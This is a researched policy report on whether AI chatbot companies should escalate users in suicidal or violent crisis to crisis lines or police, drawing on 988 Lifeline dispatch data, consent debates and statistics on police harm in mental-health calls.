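# Should AI systems call for emergency help when a user is in danger? Thresholds, consent, routing and audit, given the harms of police crisis response

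## How a call for help travels today

Some people tell chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini that they are thinking of killing themselves or hurting somebody else. The company behind the chatbot can leave the matter between the user and the software, or it can escalate, which means taking any step that involves someone else, from a review by its own staff to a call to police. The choice is hard largely because a request for urgent help in a mental-health crisis in the United States often brings armed police. Their visit can save a life, but it can also end in force, an involuntary hospital stay or a death.

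More than 49,000 people in the United States died by suicide in 2023, according to *Suicide Prevention* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. In 2024, an estimated 14.3 million adults and 2.6 million adolescents had serious thoughts of suicide, and about 5.7 million of them reported making a plan or an attempt. These figures amount to roughly three deaths a year for every thousand people with serious thoughts of suicide, so disclosing such thoughts is weak evidence by itself that an emergency is under way.

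### 988 and 911

Americans in a crisis, or people worried about them, can call 988 or 911. 988 reaches the 988 Lifeline, the national suicide and crisis line. 911 reaches a local 911 centre, which answers every kind of emergency call and is known in the trade as a public safety answering point.

The 988 Lifeline replaced the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline in July 2022. The federal Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration oversees it, and a nonprofit administers the network. Crisis counsellors at more than 200 independent local and national centres answer calls, texts and web chats at all hours. They can refer a person to a nearby clinic or connect them with a mobile crisis team where one exists. A counsellor who thinks the situation needs an ambulance or police has to call emergency services, like anybody else.

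The network routes calls by the phone's approximate location, texts by the number's area code, and chats by a zip code the person types in. If no local counsellor answers a call within about two minutes, or a text or chat within about five, it passes to a national backup centre, whose staff know less about services near the person. According to GAO, local centres answered about 83% of calls in September 2025, but only 43% of texts and 39% of chats. Over the three years of data, the average wait for a call stayed between 31 and 39 seconds, while the monthly average for a text ranged from 44 seconds to more than 12 minutes. Someone who has been typing to a chatbot will probably want to keep typing, which means a less predictable wait and a lower chance of reaching a local counsellor.

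Staff at a 911 centre decide whether to send police, fire or ambulance crews, or to transfer the caller to 988. *Most mental health crisis calls still answered by 911, not 988*, an article on the police trade site Police1, describes a script that helps dispatchers make that decision. The International Academies of Emergency Dispatch wrote the script and released it in 2024 as Protocol 41. A dispatcher works through set questions, then either sends responders or transfers the caller. While a crew is on its way, the dispatcher can coach the caller to move away from a weapon or come down from a roof. Hundreds of centres have adopted the protocol, though 40% of dispatchers surveyed by the Academies felt they lacked adequate tools for suicidal callers.

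911 still receives roughly three or four times as many mental-health contacts as the 988 Lifeline. By the academy's figure, 911 centres received at least 24 million mental-health calls in 2023. The 988 Lifeline received about 19.1 million calls, texts and chats from July 2022 to September 2025, or just under six million a year. In September 2025 it received about 673,000, a pace of roughly eight million a year. The ratio is rough because the academy has an interest in promoting its protocol, Police1 doesn't explain how the calls were counted, and both totals count repeat contacts from the same person separately.

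### Who comes to the door

A welfare check is a visit, usually by police, to see whether a person is safe. A mobile crisis team is a group of mental-health workers, sometimes with a medic or a trained peer, who go to a person in crisis, usually without police. A co-responder team is a police officer and a mental-health worker who answer calls together. GAO notes that states differ a good deal in the crisis services they can offer. Who responds to a call can therefore depend on the state.

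Any of these responders may arrive because the person asked for them, or because somebody else did, against the person's wishes or without their knowledge. Dispatch without consent means sending emergency responders to a person who has not agreed to it. Crisis lines have called this active rescue, and they use it in a small share of contacts.

### What a chatbot can reach

On its own, a chatbot can talk to the user, show a phone number or link, or display a button that starts a call from the user's own phone. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes training ChatGPT to direct suicidal users to 988 in the United States, to Samaritans in Britain, and to an online directory of helplines elsewhere.

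General chatbots cannot call 911, text it or silently alert the local 911 centre, according to an undated Police1 column by a former dispatcher who has also helped 911 centres adopt new technology. The user has to contact 911 themselves.

Could an assistant that places phone calls get round this? It would solve the dialling and little else. The column takes up almost exactly that case, a bot that makes an internet call and reads a short summary to the call taker, and four problems remain:

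- **Location.** A chat service often has no address good enough to send a crew to. Hotel wi-fi, borrowed devices and software that masks a user's location all defeat a guess from the internet connection.
- **Routing.** The call has to reach the right centre in the right county, which is hard for a service with users all over the world.
- **Callback.** The dispatcher needs to ring back, confirm details and deal with hang-ups, and an account with a throwaway email address may have no phone number.
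- **False alarms.** Software that takes dark humour or song lyrics for a suicide note would send police to somebody's home, and 911 centres already contend with malicious hoax calls of that kind.

A company employee who phoned for help would face some of the same trouble. Under the routing rule for calls, an employee in San Francisco who called 988 about a user in Ohio would ordinarily reach a centre near San Francisco.

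The columnist prefers designs that involve both the user's agreement and a human. In one, the user enrols beforehand with a verified phone number, home address and emergency contacts, and agrees that the service may share their location in a crisis. In another, the chatbot offers a live counsellor and passes on a short summary; the counsellor then decides whether to keep talking, bring in a mobile crisis team or call 911. This second design would require nothing new from the 911 centre, which would get a call from a person with better information than usual. A more distant possibility is a standard data message from AI services to 911 centres that lists source, time, location and confidence. Supervisors could choose whether to act on it.

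Automated systems flag worrying conversations for company employees to read. Unlike the software, these employees can already write to a relative or call a police department.

### The ladder of steps

The possible responses run from the mildest to the most forceful roughly as follows.

1. **Give information.** The chatbot shows the number of a crisis line. The user decides what to do with it and no other person learns of the conversation.
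2. **Connect the user, with consent.** The chatbot or the company puts the user in touch with a human helper. The best form is a warm handoff, in which the first party stays until the second has answered. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, cite research on adolescents with depression and anxiety in which warm handoffs worked significantly better than electronic referrals. They leave open whether a chatbot can perform one.
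3. **Notify a person the user chose.** A trusted contact is someone whom the user has named in advance to be told if the user seems in danger. In ChatGPT's version, as described in Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend*, the user gets a warning, staff review the case, and the contact then receives a short message without a transcript.
4. **Ask a health responder to go.** This means a mobile crisis team or an ambulance. The company now needs to know where the user is, which it did not need for any of the milder steps.
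5. **Ask police to go.** The usual form is a welfare check.

The ladder is less orderly in practice. A user may agree to an ambulance, or even ask for police, so the top two steps do not always override the user's wishes. A company that asks for a health responder may also not get one. If the request goes through 911, the centre chooses the crew, and a county with no mobile team may send an ambulance, a patrol car or both. A company therefore cannot guarantee that it will keep to a policy that permits step 4 and forbids step 5.

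### Danger to oneself and danger to others

Policies treat a user who may die by suicide differently from a user who may attack somebody. In August 2025, OpenAI said that it might tell police about imminent threats of serious physical harm to others, but that it was not referring self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy. The distinction remains in OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), under which the company notifies police of imminent and credible risk to others but urges suicidal users to seek help themselves. In early 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that referred self-harm cases to police. Minors are a partial exception, since OpenAI (2025) has told families that it may give parents or emergency responders the information they need to protect a teenager.

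Beyond company caution, one reason for the split is that a threat to others has a potential victim who is not in the conversation, has agreed to nothing and may not know of the danger. An attack in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, was an example of a missed case. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to the Canadian government that the company had banned the attacker's account in June 2025 after human review, but had not told police because it saw no credible and imminent planning. Under its later, looser criteria, it would have told them.

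When a user is at risk of self-harm, a report meant to protect them also breaks their confidence. They bear the consequences if the report is mistaken, and of whatever happens when police arrive. The experience may also lead them, and others who hear of it, to keep quiet. Saltz and Leibowicz describe people who avoid disclosing suicidal thoughts because they fear involuntary hospitalisation. A threshold that suits threats of violence therefore cannot simply be applied to self-harm, though self-harm may still belong on the ladder's upper rungs. Some users pose both risks, such as a man who threatens his partner and then himself, and a policy has to settle in advance which rule applies to them.

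### How many people

The best available estimate, from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), is that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people every week. The estimate covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, so the number who mention suicidal thoughts of any kind is presumably higher. Press reports usually describe the figure more broadly, as more than a million users who express suicidal thoughts.

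The figure is still an estimate from an automated system. OpenAI warned that small changes in method could shift it a lot, and that the system has to flag some people who are not at that risk to catch a useful share of those who are. No newer count has replaced it. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (September 2026) still used the 2025 data.

For comparison, the 988 Lifeline received about 157,000 contacts a week in September 2025, including many from people who were distressed but not suicidal. The two figures cover different populations, since ChatGPT has users all over the world and the Lifeline serves one country. Even so, if a tenth of those 1.2 million users lived in the United States and each contacted 988 once, the line's load would rise by about three quarters. Sending responders to every flagged user is out of the question on volume alone.

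Some of these users may tell only the chatbot. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), by Rhitu Chatterjee, describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who before her death confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. Cases like hers drive the debate over escalation, and people draw opposite lessons from them.

Some people think a company should never send anyone to a user without the user's consent, because the visit can do harm and the fear of it keeps people from speaking. Others would allow dispatch without consent only as a last resort, when a user is at imminent risk and every step the user might accept has failed. Still others would give companies a duty to report like that of clinicians, who must break confidentiality when a patient is in imminent danger.

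## When crisis lines send help without consent

The people who run crisis lines had to decide whether to override a suicidal person's wishes decades before AI companies did. Counsellors in the 988 Lifeline's network must first try everything short of emergency services that the caller will accept. If that fails and they think the caller is about to die, they must call emergency services, even without the caller's consent.

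The Lifeline wrote its first national policy on imminent risk in response to evidence that counsellors were doing too little. *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal* (Drapeau, 2024), a white paper for Vibrant Emotional Health, the nonprofit that administers the Lifeline, traces the policy to a 2007 study by Mishara and colleagues. Researchers listened in on calls to an earlier national network and heard 33 in which a suicide attempt was under way. Counsellors sent emergency services in six of them, eight callers changed their minds, and in ten cases the counsellor began no rescue. The Lifeline finished introducing the policy across its centres in 2012 (Draper and Murphy, *Helping callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline*).

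The 988 Lifeline put a new version of its policy, the *Suicide Safety Policy* (2024), into effect in December 2022 and revised it in June 2024. The new version dropped the term "active rescue", but Jess Stohlmann-Rainey, a former crisis line director, told Mad in America, a website critical of psychiatry, that in practice it was "not that different" from the old one.

### From the first question to dispatch

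Counsellors have to ask every person about suicide, whatever their reason for getting in touch. 988 Lifeline's supplemental guide, *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)*, prescribes two questions. One is whether the person has thought about suicide that day or in the few days before. The other is "Have you taken any action to harm yourself today?", which counsellors ask to find out whether it is safe to go on talking. They may rephrase both questions, but should ask them within about the first five minutes of a call or the first five to seven messages of a chat.

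If the person says yes to the question about thoughts, the counsellor does a safety assessment, which explores their desire to die, their intent, their capability to act on it, and the "buffers" that might hold them back, such as friends or reasons for living. If they say yes to the question about action, the counsellor goes straight to finding out whether an attempt is in progress.

Counsellors can send help without consent if a suicide attempt is in progress or the risk is imminent. An attempt is in progress if the person has already done something that was meant to kill them or could, such as taking pills. Risk is imminent if the counsellor believes the person is likely to seriously harm or kill themselves "in the very near future" unless somebody acts. The guide doesn't define this period in hours. A stated desire and intent to die, together with the capability, may be enough to meet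 this standard. Somebody standing on a bridge or holding a gun could fit either category. Under the guide, counsellors should try to reduce the danger before they send anyone.

Drapeau concedes that two counsellors may judge the same caller differently under this definition. He also quotes the psychiatrist Robert Simon, who wrote in 2006 that talk of imminence "casts a spell of certitude where none exists".

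Once a counsellor has found imminent risk, they must use the least invasive intervention that can keep the person safe. The caller might agree to a safety plan, hand a weapon to a friend, accept a follow-up call or travel to a hospital. Centres must keep a list of local alternatives to 911, such as mobile crisis teams, and teach counsellors how to reach them. As a last resort, the counsellor must send help without consent if the person remains "unwilling and/or unable" to secure their own safety, or if an attempt is already under way.

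Two definitions in the guide affect how to read the statistics. "Involuntary" covers callers who have passed out as well as those who have refused. "Emergency service intervention" means police, fire or ambulance crews, and excludes mobile crisis teams and even co-responder teams that include a police officer.

The 988 Lifeline requires its centres to have a supervisor reachable at all hours, and a colleague of the same rank does not qualify. Each centre decides when a counsellor must consult the supervisor. The Lifeline considers approval before any dispatch ideal but does not require it. Under Mental Health Minnesota's *988 policies and procedures*, a counsellor at that member centre judges imminent risk in consultation with a supervisor "if available".

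Review afterwards is stricter. A supervisor must review every emergency dispatch that a counsellor requested through a 911 centre, whether or not the person consented, ideally within 72 hours. Using a set form, the supervisor checks whether the counsellor tried to get consent, exhausted the other options and asked about a psychiatric advance directive, a document in which a person sets out their treatment wishes before a crisis. The counsellor's centre must also try to confirm that responders reached the person. Under the definition above, a co-responder team sent without consent apparently does not need a supervisor's review, but the centre must still confirm that the team made contact.

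### How often it happens

For years the only public figure was that fewer than 2% of calls led to emergency services. Drapeau's white paper was the first to break that figure down. The largest data set covers 1,968,317 calls from a changing subset of centres between October 2019 and September 2023. Between 84 and 92 centres contributed while Vibrant paid a stipend for the data, but by the last quarter only 20 of the more than 200 in the network did.

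Those centres recorded 38,759 dispatches, or 2.0% of calls. The caller had consented in 16,779 cases and had not in 16,402. In nearly all the rest, responders could not find the person, and the records do not show whether there was consent. Dispatch without consent happened on 0.8% of calls, or 1.1% if everyone who was not found had refused. CBS News' *Will 988 call the police* rounded this to 1%. The total of 2.0% may be slightly high, because the reporting form seems to have double-counted the people who were not found, and it falls to 1.7% without them.

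A second data set covers a shorter period but is much more complete, with 163 centres reporting on 557,567 calls over six months of 2021. Involuntary dispatches made up 0.7% of those calls. Adding calls made about somebody else raises the figure to 1.0%, provided the two counts don't overlap. An average of about 1% therefore seems fairly solid for the years just before and after the launch of 988. It covers only phone calls and relies on centres' own reports, which have some gaps and duplicates.

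The form counted police, ambulances, mobile crisis teams and hospital emergency departments together as "emergency rescue", so the rate doesn't show how often police came. The data also don't show what happened to anyone after responders arrived.

Critics object to the denominator. Many people call 988 about loneliness, money or a relative's illness, and nobody would send an ambulance to them. An earlier article on Mad in America used Lifeline data in which about 20% of callers wanted to discuss suicidal feelings. If all the dispatches go to that fifth, 2% of calls becomes one suicidal caller in ten. Gould, Lake and colleagues (2016), in *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline*, put the suicidal share at a quarter, and Mad in America suspected that it had since dropped to about 15% as 988 advertised itself more widely. The choice makes a good deal of difference:

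| Share of callers who are suicidal | If 1% of all calls end in dispatch without consent | If 2% of all calls end in any dispatch |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4% of suicidal callers (1 in 25) | 8% (1 in 12.5) |
| 20% | 5% (1 in 20) | 10% (1 in 10) |
| 15% | about 7% (1 in 15) | about 13% (1 in 7.5) |

The critics' arithmetic is consistent with a direct count. In a 2007 study by Gould and colleagues, which Drapeau summarises, counsellors contacted emergency services for 136 of 1,085 suicidal callers, or one in eight. But that figure, like the 2%, includes people who agreed. Mad in America arrived at 81,000 detentions in ten months by counting every dispatch as coerced and every coerced caller as a psychiatric inpatient. The data support neither assumption. Among the dispatches for which the white paper reports whether the caller consented, about half had consent. The article fairly questions how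 much agreement means when, as some callers report, the counsellor has told them that police will come either way.

The rate among suicidal callers is the right one to quote to somebody with suicidal thoughts who is wondering whether to call. About 1 in 20 of those callers had help sent without their consent. Among callers whom counsellors judged to be at imminent risk, the rate was about 1 in 4 (16,402 dispatches without consent against 66,209 imminent-risk calls). This second figure is approximate because centres reported the two categories separately.

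The base to which a dispatch rate is applied matters even more for an AI company. If OpenAI sent help without consent to 1 in 20 of the 1.2 million ChatGPT users in its weekly estimate, that would be 60,000 dispatches a week. The Lifeline received 15.8 million calls from July 2022 to March 2026, according to KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026), and 1% of those is roughly 43,000 a year. Even allowing for users abroad, a company that copied the crisis lines' rate would send help on a scale that no crisis line has tried.

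### What counsellors do on the riskiest calls

Gould and colleagues' 2016 study gives the most detailed picture of such calls. For several months of 2012, 132 counsellors at eight Lifeline centres filled in a form after each call from someone they believed to be at imminent risk, a term they interpreted for themselves. They reported on 491 calls.

On 121 of these calls (24.6%), the counsellor sent emergency services without the caller's collaboration. On 94 (19.1%), the caller agreed to have them sent. On 192 (39.1%), the danger fell enough during the conversation that nobody needed to be sent. Callers who had seemed at imminent risk of dying often accepted something milder, such as a safety plan or a relative's company. Mobile crisis teams, which critics and the Lifeline both prefer to police, went out on only about 27 calls, five of them without consent.

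Counsellors knew of an attempt in progress on 99 of the calls. Emergency services were sent to 47.5% of these callers without their collaboration and to another 30.3% with their agreement. On ten of the 99 calls, counsellors reduced the risk without emergency services.

Who answered the call seems to have mattered. Volunteers intervened without consent on 43% of their calls and paid staff on 24%, including the few cases in which they contacted a relative or a mobile team instead of emergency services. Counsellors who spent more hours a week on the phones did it less often. The caller's engagement made a bigger difference, with counsellors intervening without consent for 18% of engaged callers and 54% of those who were not engaged. The caller's condition must explain some of that gap, since a person who is drunk or already losing consciousness cannot engage much.

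If an AI company phoned the Lifeline about a user, it would count as a third-party caller. *Third-party callers to the national suicide prevention lifeline* (Gould, Lake and colleagues, 2022) collected reports from 30 counsellors at six centres on 172 such calls about people at imminent risk. Somebody contacted emergency services in 58.1% of cases, according to Drapeau's summary. In the 2021 data from 163 centres, involuntary dispatches outnumbered voluntary ones by 1,316 to 744 on third-party calls, while the two were almost equal on calls from the person at risk. To address this, the policy is to bring the person at risk into the conversation where possible, for instance through a three-way call. An AI company is well placed to do that because it already has an open channel to the user.

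### Does it save lives?

No study cited here shows that sending help without consent prevents deaths. The 2016 study recorded what counsellors did up to the end of the call, but not whether callers survived.

The most encouraging result for the Lifeline concerns talking to a counsellor. In *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*, Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025) interviewed 437 suicidal callers to 12 centres, on average about two weeks after their calls, and 88.1% said the call had stopped them from killing themselves, either a little or a lot. The study does not measure the effect of dispatching help, because counsellors did not invite callers who needed emergency services to take part. It also had no comparison group and included only people who agreed to be interviewed.

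Research on crisis lines in general has the same gap. RAND's *Suicide Prevention Hotlines in California* reported that no empirical study had yet shown hotlines to reduce suicide rates in a community, but said that emergency crews "may save a caller's life". A later review, *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, covers nine studies of telephone lines. All nine found less suicidal distress after the call, but distress is much easier to measure than death. A fair test of dispatch would need to follow similar callers who did and did not have responders sent to them. Because counsellors send responders to the callers they think are in most danger, a simple comparison could make dispatch appear to increase deaths even if it prevented them.

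Common sense strongly supports sending an ambulance to a person who has swallowed a lethal dose, even without studies of crisis lines. The argument is weaker for a person who might act tonight, because the benefit depends on the counsellor's prediction being right and on the visit helping more than it hurts. A spokesperson for the Lifeline's federal overseer told Mad in America that emergency responses were warranted "namely when a suicide attempt is in progress". In the 2016 study, though, counsellors reported that no attempt was in progress on 76 of the 136 calls where they intervened without consent, so more than half of those interventions rested on a prediction.

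### Lines that wait for consent

Some crisis lines, including Trans Lifeline, a peer-support line run by and for transgender people, never call emergency services unless the caller agrees. *The Problem with 988* (Leigh, Latty and colleagues, 2024), published by Trans Lifeline, makes the fullest case against 988's practice of sending help without consent. It draws on 210 survey responses and 26 interviews with people who have been through mental-health crises.

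Interviewees described police violence, forced medication and assault after a hotline sent responders to them. Some said they hid how suicidal they were to keep police away. Others objected to the compulsory safety questions, which one felt they had to get through before anyone would listen. Leigh and colleagues want an end to suicide risk assessments and to interventions without consent. Until then, they want every conversation to start with a warning that the hotline may intervene without the person's consent. Trans Lifeline helped fund the work. The interviews show what can go wrong, but a sample like this cannot show how common such experiences are. The white paper contains no outcomes to compare with these accounts.

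The report is weaker on numbers. It concludes that 988's figure of 2% is probably a serious underestimate, citing a 2022 survey of state crisis lines in which an average of 3.6% of calls led to police being sent, with a maximum of 17.3%. But the survey included lines outside the 988 network, and a few states with very high rates pulled the average above the median, which was 2.0%.

It has a better case on secrecy. The researchers sent public-records requests to the federal agency in July 2022 and June 2023, and the partial reply they got in July 2024 contained nothing on emergency interventions. Of the 988-affiliated hotlines they asked for data, only the Trevor Project, a line for LGBTQ+ young people, filled in the form. A hotline has to accept 988's rule on imminent risk to join the network, and only members can receive 988 funding, so a line that insists on consent gives up that money.

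The Lifeline answers such criticism in *Why might the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline utilize any sort of...* (2024), which gives three reasons for overriding a refusal. First, people are usually ambivalent about dying until the very end, and a person who calls a suicide prevention service has shown some of that ambivalence. Second, suicidal distress narrows thinking, so the person cannot see other ways out of the pain. Third, psychosis, alcohol or drugs may impair their judgment further.

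In the same document, the Lifeline acknowledges the "questionable efficacy of a law enforcement response" and the trauma and cost that a forced hospital stay can bring. It requires centres to train counsellors on the danger that armed police pose to people in crisis. It cites a literature review and expert consensus as evidence, but names no study in which dispatch without consent saved lives. Drapeau told CBS News he doubted that the Lifeline could abolish involuntary interventions completely, because a person who has injured themselves in a suicide attempt during the call needs a medical response.

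The dispute is about whether a refusal made in the middle of a crisis deserves the same respect as one made on an ordinary day, and about how many people each rule would harm, which neither side has counted. If a line always waits for consent, some callers whom an ambulance could have reached will probably die, but if it overrides refusals, it will send police to some people who would have lived anyway.

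The argument about ambivalence also applies poorly to chatbots. Someone who dials 988 has chosen a service whose declared purpose is to prevent suicide, while someone using a general chatbot may have come for help with a cover letter and mentioned wanting to die along the way. Telling anyone at all may be a sign of ambivalence, but a weaker one, and an AI company that relied on it would be stretching the argument. The points about narrowed thinking and impaired judgment apply to both callers and chatbot users.

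### Differences between centres

A caller's chance of being sent help without consent depends partly on which centre answers. In 2007, the Lifeline reviewed 42,242 calls to four of its centres. One centre sent emergency services on 0.5% of calls and another on 8.5%. For third-party calls, the rate ranged from zero to 20.1%. Differences between callers may explain part of this variation. *Characteristics and Proximal Outcomes of Calls Made to Suicide Crisis Hotlines* (2017), a study of 241 monitored calls to ten California hotlines, found that the share of callers at risk of suicide ranged from 3% to 57%. A centre with many suicidal callers will send emergency services more often, even if its counsellors are patient.

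Counsellors described uneven practice well after the national policy arrived. Fichter (2024) surveyed 47 counsellors at 20 centres, including 35 who had worked on 988, for *The 2023 CrisisCrowd Crisis Counselor Survey*. Asked about their centre's approach to active intervention, 42% were extremely satisfied and 25% were not satisfied at all. Fichter recruited them through social media and LinkedIn, so the percentages are weak evidence about counsellors in general. The counsellors' accounts are more useful. Some could get a supervisor's advice during a difficult call, while others struggled to. Some had to keep certain calls to 15 minutes, which leaves little time to persuade a caller to accept a milder step.

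The centres also differed on whether to tell the caller. Some train counsellors to say that they are calling 911 without the caller's agreement, so that the caller is not surprised when responders arrive. Others train counsellors never to mention it, though some of those counsellors wished they could. The national policy has a rule for when to send help over a person's objection, but the text that binds every centre has no rule on whether to tell the person.

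## What happens when police answer a mental-health call

Police in the United States killed 1,314 people in 2025, according to *Mapping Police Violence*, a count kept by Campaign Zero, which campaigns against police violence. That was 5% fewer than in 2024 and the first fall in six years. The total includes many deaths unrelated to mental health, so it is a poor measure of the danger of sending police to a suicidal person.

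### Deaths in mental-health cases

Estimates of the share of these deaths that involve mental health range from 8% to nearly 60% because researchers count different things. The high figures include people who seemed mentally ill, regardless of why police were there. *A Closer Look at Behavioral Health Crises and Police Responses* (2025), from the California think tank PPIC, uses officers' own reports, in which "erratic behavior" is enough for a case to count. Ward, Fix and colleagues (2025), in *Mental and behavioral health characteristics among individuals injuriously shot by police*, searched news stories and public records for signs of mental illness or intoxication. MindSite News' *Police Often Use Force on Black People* uses a *Washington Post* database that recorded signs of mental illness in people police shot dead.

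The low figures depend on why police came. Sam Fischer, a researcher at the Harvard Injury Control Research Center, gave one to CBS News for *Harvard researchers investigate link between mental health crises and police shootings* (2026). *The Violent Intersection of Police Response and Mental Health Crises* (Rapport and Weerasinghe, 2025) reports a count for 2024. *National Burden of Injury and Deaths From Shootings by Police* (Ward, Cepeda and colleagues, 2024), a Johns Hopkins study, gives another.

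| Deaths in the count | Mental-health share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in encounters with California police where officers reported a mental-health condition | Over 40% a year in 2017–2020, nearly 60% in 2022 | PPIC |
| Fatal police shootings that involved mental illness or substance use, 2015–2020 | 28% | Ward and colleagues (2025) |
| Fatal police shootings of people with signs of mental illness, 2015–2024 | About 20% | *Washington Post*, in MindSite News |
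| Fatal police shootings in response to a behavioural-health call, years not given | 12% | Fischer, in CBS News |
| Police killings in response to a reported mental-health crisis or erratic behaviour, 2024 | About 9% | Rapport and Weerasinghe |
| Fatal police shootings that began as a suicidal or behavioural-health crisis or a welfare check, 2015–2020 | 8% | Ward and colleagues (2024) |

The figures in all but the first and fourth rows come from dividing one published count by another. The 9%, for instance, is 119 deaths divided by a 2024 total of about 1,380.

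Only the high figures include cases such as a man with schizophrenia whom police shoot at a traffic stop. Such cases are common. Of the 2,454 people in the 2025 paper whose shootings involved mental health or substance use, 23% came into contact with police because of a suicidal or behavioural-health crisis and 4% because of a welfare check. Another 18% were in domestic incidents and 8% in traffic stops.

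Dispatchers also don't always know when they are sending officers to a mental-health crisis. The paper identifies 775 people shot after officers were sent to what news reports or officials described as a mental-health crisis, but only 412 of those calls were dispatched as one. The low figures therefore miss some real crises.

Contexts' *Mental Illness Affects Police Fatal Shootings* examines 1,340 killings by police and finds that a 911 call from family or a friend led to the police contact in 41% of the killings of people with a mental illness, compared with 12% of the other killings.

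The lower figures matter more for an escalation policy, because dispatchers would normally classify a company's report as a suicidal crisis or a welfare check. They also agree fairly well with one another, at roughly 80 to 120 deaths a year. Fischer's 12% is the least documented, because he had not yet published the data and CBS News quoted him on the share "at that time" without giving the years.

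### How deadly the shootings are

For the Johns Hopkins study, 15 students reviewed 14,155 incidents in the Gun Violence Archive, a database built mostly from news reports. They kept the 10,308 in which police shot and injured somebody between 2015 and 2020. Police injured 10,615 people in those incidents, and 5,874 (55%) died.

Of the 155 shootings that began as welfare checks, 101 (65%) were fatal, as were 392 (62%) of the 630 that began as suicidal or behavioural-health crises. Among shootings that began with calls about shots already fired, 55% were fatal. The university's press release, carried by Medical Xpress as *Study of fatal and nonfatal shootings by police reveals racial disparities* (2024), described welfare checks as "74 percent more likely to be associated with fatal injury" than calls about shots fired.

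The 74% figure compares the odds of dying among people whom police had already shot. It doesn't show that police are more likely to kill somebody on a welfare check than at a gunfight, because the study includes only shootings and has no data on the visits where nobody fired, which are nearly all of them. The same limit applies to its finding that the odds of death were 46% higher when a dispatcher had sent the officers than when the officers had started the encounter themselves.

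The raw counts are more useful for judging how often a welfare check ends in a shooting. There are about 26 such shootings a year nationwide, 17 of them fatal.

Weapons may partly explain why these shootings are deadlier. In an editorial published with the study, the criminologist Justin Nix notes that people armed with knives had nearly twice the odds of dying that unarmed people had. In the 2025 paper, a quarter of the people shot in mental-health cases held a knife, compared with 11% in other cases. But after the researchers adjusted for weapons and other circumstances, the odds of death were still 46% higher in mental-health cases. (The 46% figure for dispatched calls is a separate result.) Neither paper includes shots that missed, and Nix estimates that 28% of police shootings injure nobody.

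### The risk per call

The figures above allow a rough estimate of how often a mental-health call ends in a fatal police shooting. Police shoot dead about 1,000 people a year. If 12% of those deaths arise from behavioural-health calls, and 911 centres receive 24 million such calls a year, then:

0.12 × 1,000 deaths ÷ 24 million calls = 5 deaths per million calls

That is one death for every 200,000 calls, but the inputs are doubtful, especially the number of calls. *911 and Behavioral Health* (2026), a brief from the National Association of Counties, repeats the figure of 24 million as an estimate. Slides on the National Academies website show how such a figure is calculated, by taking the 240 to 250 million calls that 911 receives each year and assuming, "conservatively", that 10% are about mental health or suicide.

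Other estimates of the share of calls that involve mental health vary widely. Crisis Now, a newsletter on crisis care, cites an estimate from the Vera Institute, a research group, of about 20%, and more than 35% in places such as Baltimore. Montgomery County (2025), in Maryland, logged 15,040 mental-health calls among 848,289 in 2024, or under 2%. Perhaps the county counts only calls that a dispatcher coded as mental health, while the broader estimates include calls where the problem emerged later. The United States has no central database of 911 calls that could resolve the difference.

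| Share of 911 calls about mental health | Calls a year | Deaths per million calls, at 120 deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 48 million | 2.5 |
| 10% | 24 million | 5 |
| 1.8% | 4.3 million | 28 |

Using the Johns Hopkins count of about 82 fatal incidents a year instead of 120 lowers each rate by roughly a third. A reasonable range is 2 to 28 deaths per million calls, with 5 as a working figure.

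The risk per police visit must be higher than the risk per call. Police shootings happen only on visits, and there are fewer visits than calls because dispatchers handle many calls without sending officers and several people may call about the same incident. If police went to half of the 24 million calls, the rate would be 10 deaths per million visits. If they went to a quarter, it would be 20. Nobody has the national data to tell which estimate is closer to the true rate.

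The risk is probably even higher for the people an AI company would report. Many mental-health calls are about someone who is confused, distressed or making noise, whereas a company would be reporting users it thought were about to die, some of them with a gun in the house.

The rate at which police kill people also varies widely by state. By Campaign Zero's count, police in New Mexico killed 1.36 people per 100,000 residents in 2025, about 17 times the rate in New Jersey. Police in Rhode Island killed nobody in 2024 or 2025. These rates cover all police killings, not only those on mental-health calls. David Hemenway, who directs the Harvard centre, told CBS News that police kill more people in states with more guns.

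Finally, the calculation covers only shootings by police, so it leaves out deaths from restraint or electric-shock weapons and suicides after officers arrive. In April 2026, for example, a 38-year-old man in Raymond, New Hampshire, exchanged gunfire with police and then, according to investigators, killed himself.

### Force that does not kill

Police use non-fatal force on people in crisis far more often than they kill them, but non-fatal force is harder to count. Reporters from MindSite News, a mental-health news site, and students at Northwestern University's Medill journalism school spent two years asking the 100 largest American cities for their records of mental-health 911 calls and police use of force. Records from 16 cities were good enough to match individual calls to uses of force. In those cities, MindSite News found that police used non-fatal force on someone after a mental-health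 call almost 5,000 times over about a decade. They used it on 78 people in crisis for every one they killed.

In San Diego, police killed eight people in crisis between 2016 and 2022 and used nonfatal force on more than 1,500. In Portland, Oregon, they killed five between 2017 and 2022 and used nonfatal force on more than 700. The nonfatal force included batons, pepper spray, electric shocks and gunfire.

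Some cities record any physical contact, handcuffing or just displaying a Taser as force, while others use a narrower definition, so the 5,000 incidents are not equally serious. The ratio of 78 to 1 is also skewed in the other direction, because the deaths include encounters that did not begin with a 911 call, while the non-fatal incidents all began with one.

Police shoot dead roughly 205 people with signs of mental illness each year. If the ratio from the sixteen cities held nationally, that would imply about 16,000 non-fatal uses of force, or one for every 1,500 of the 24 million calls. Sixteen cities that happened to keep good records are a weak basis for a national estimate, but they suggest an order of magnitude: a person is perhaps a hundred times more likely to suffer non-fatal force than to be killed.

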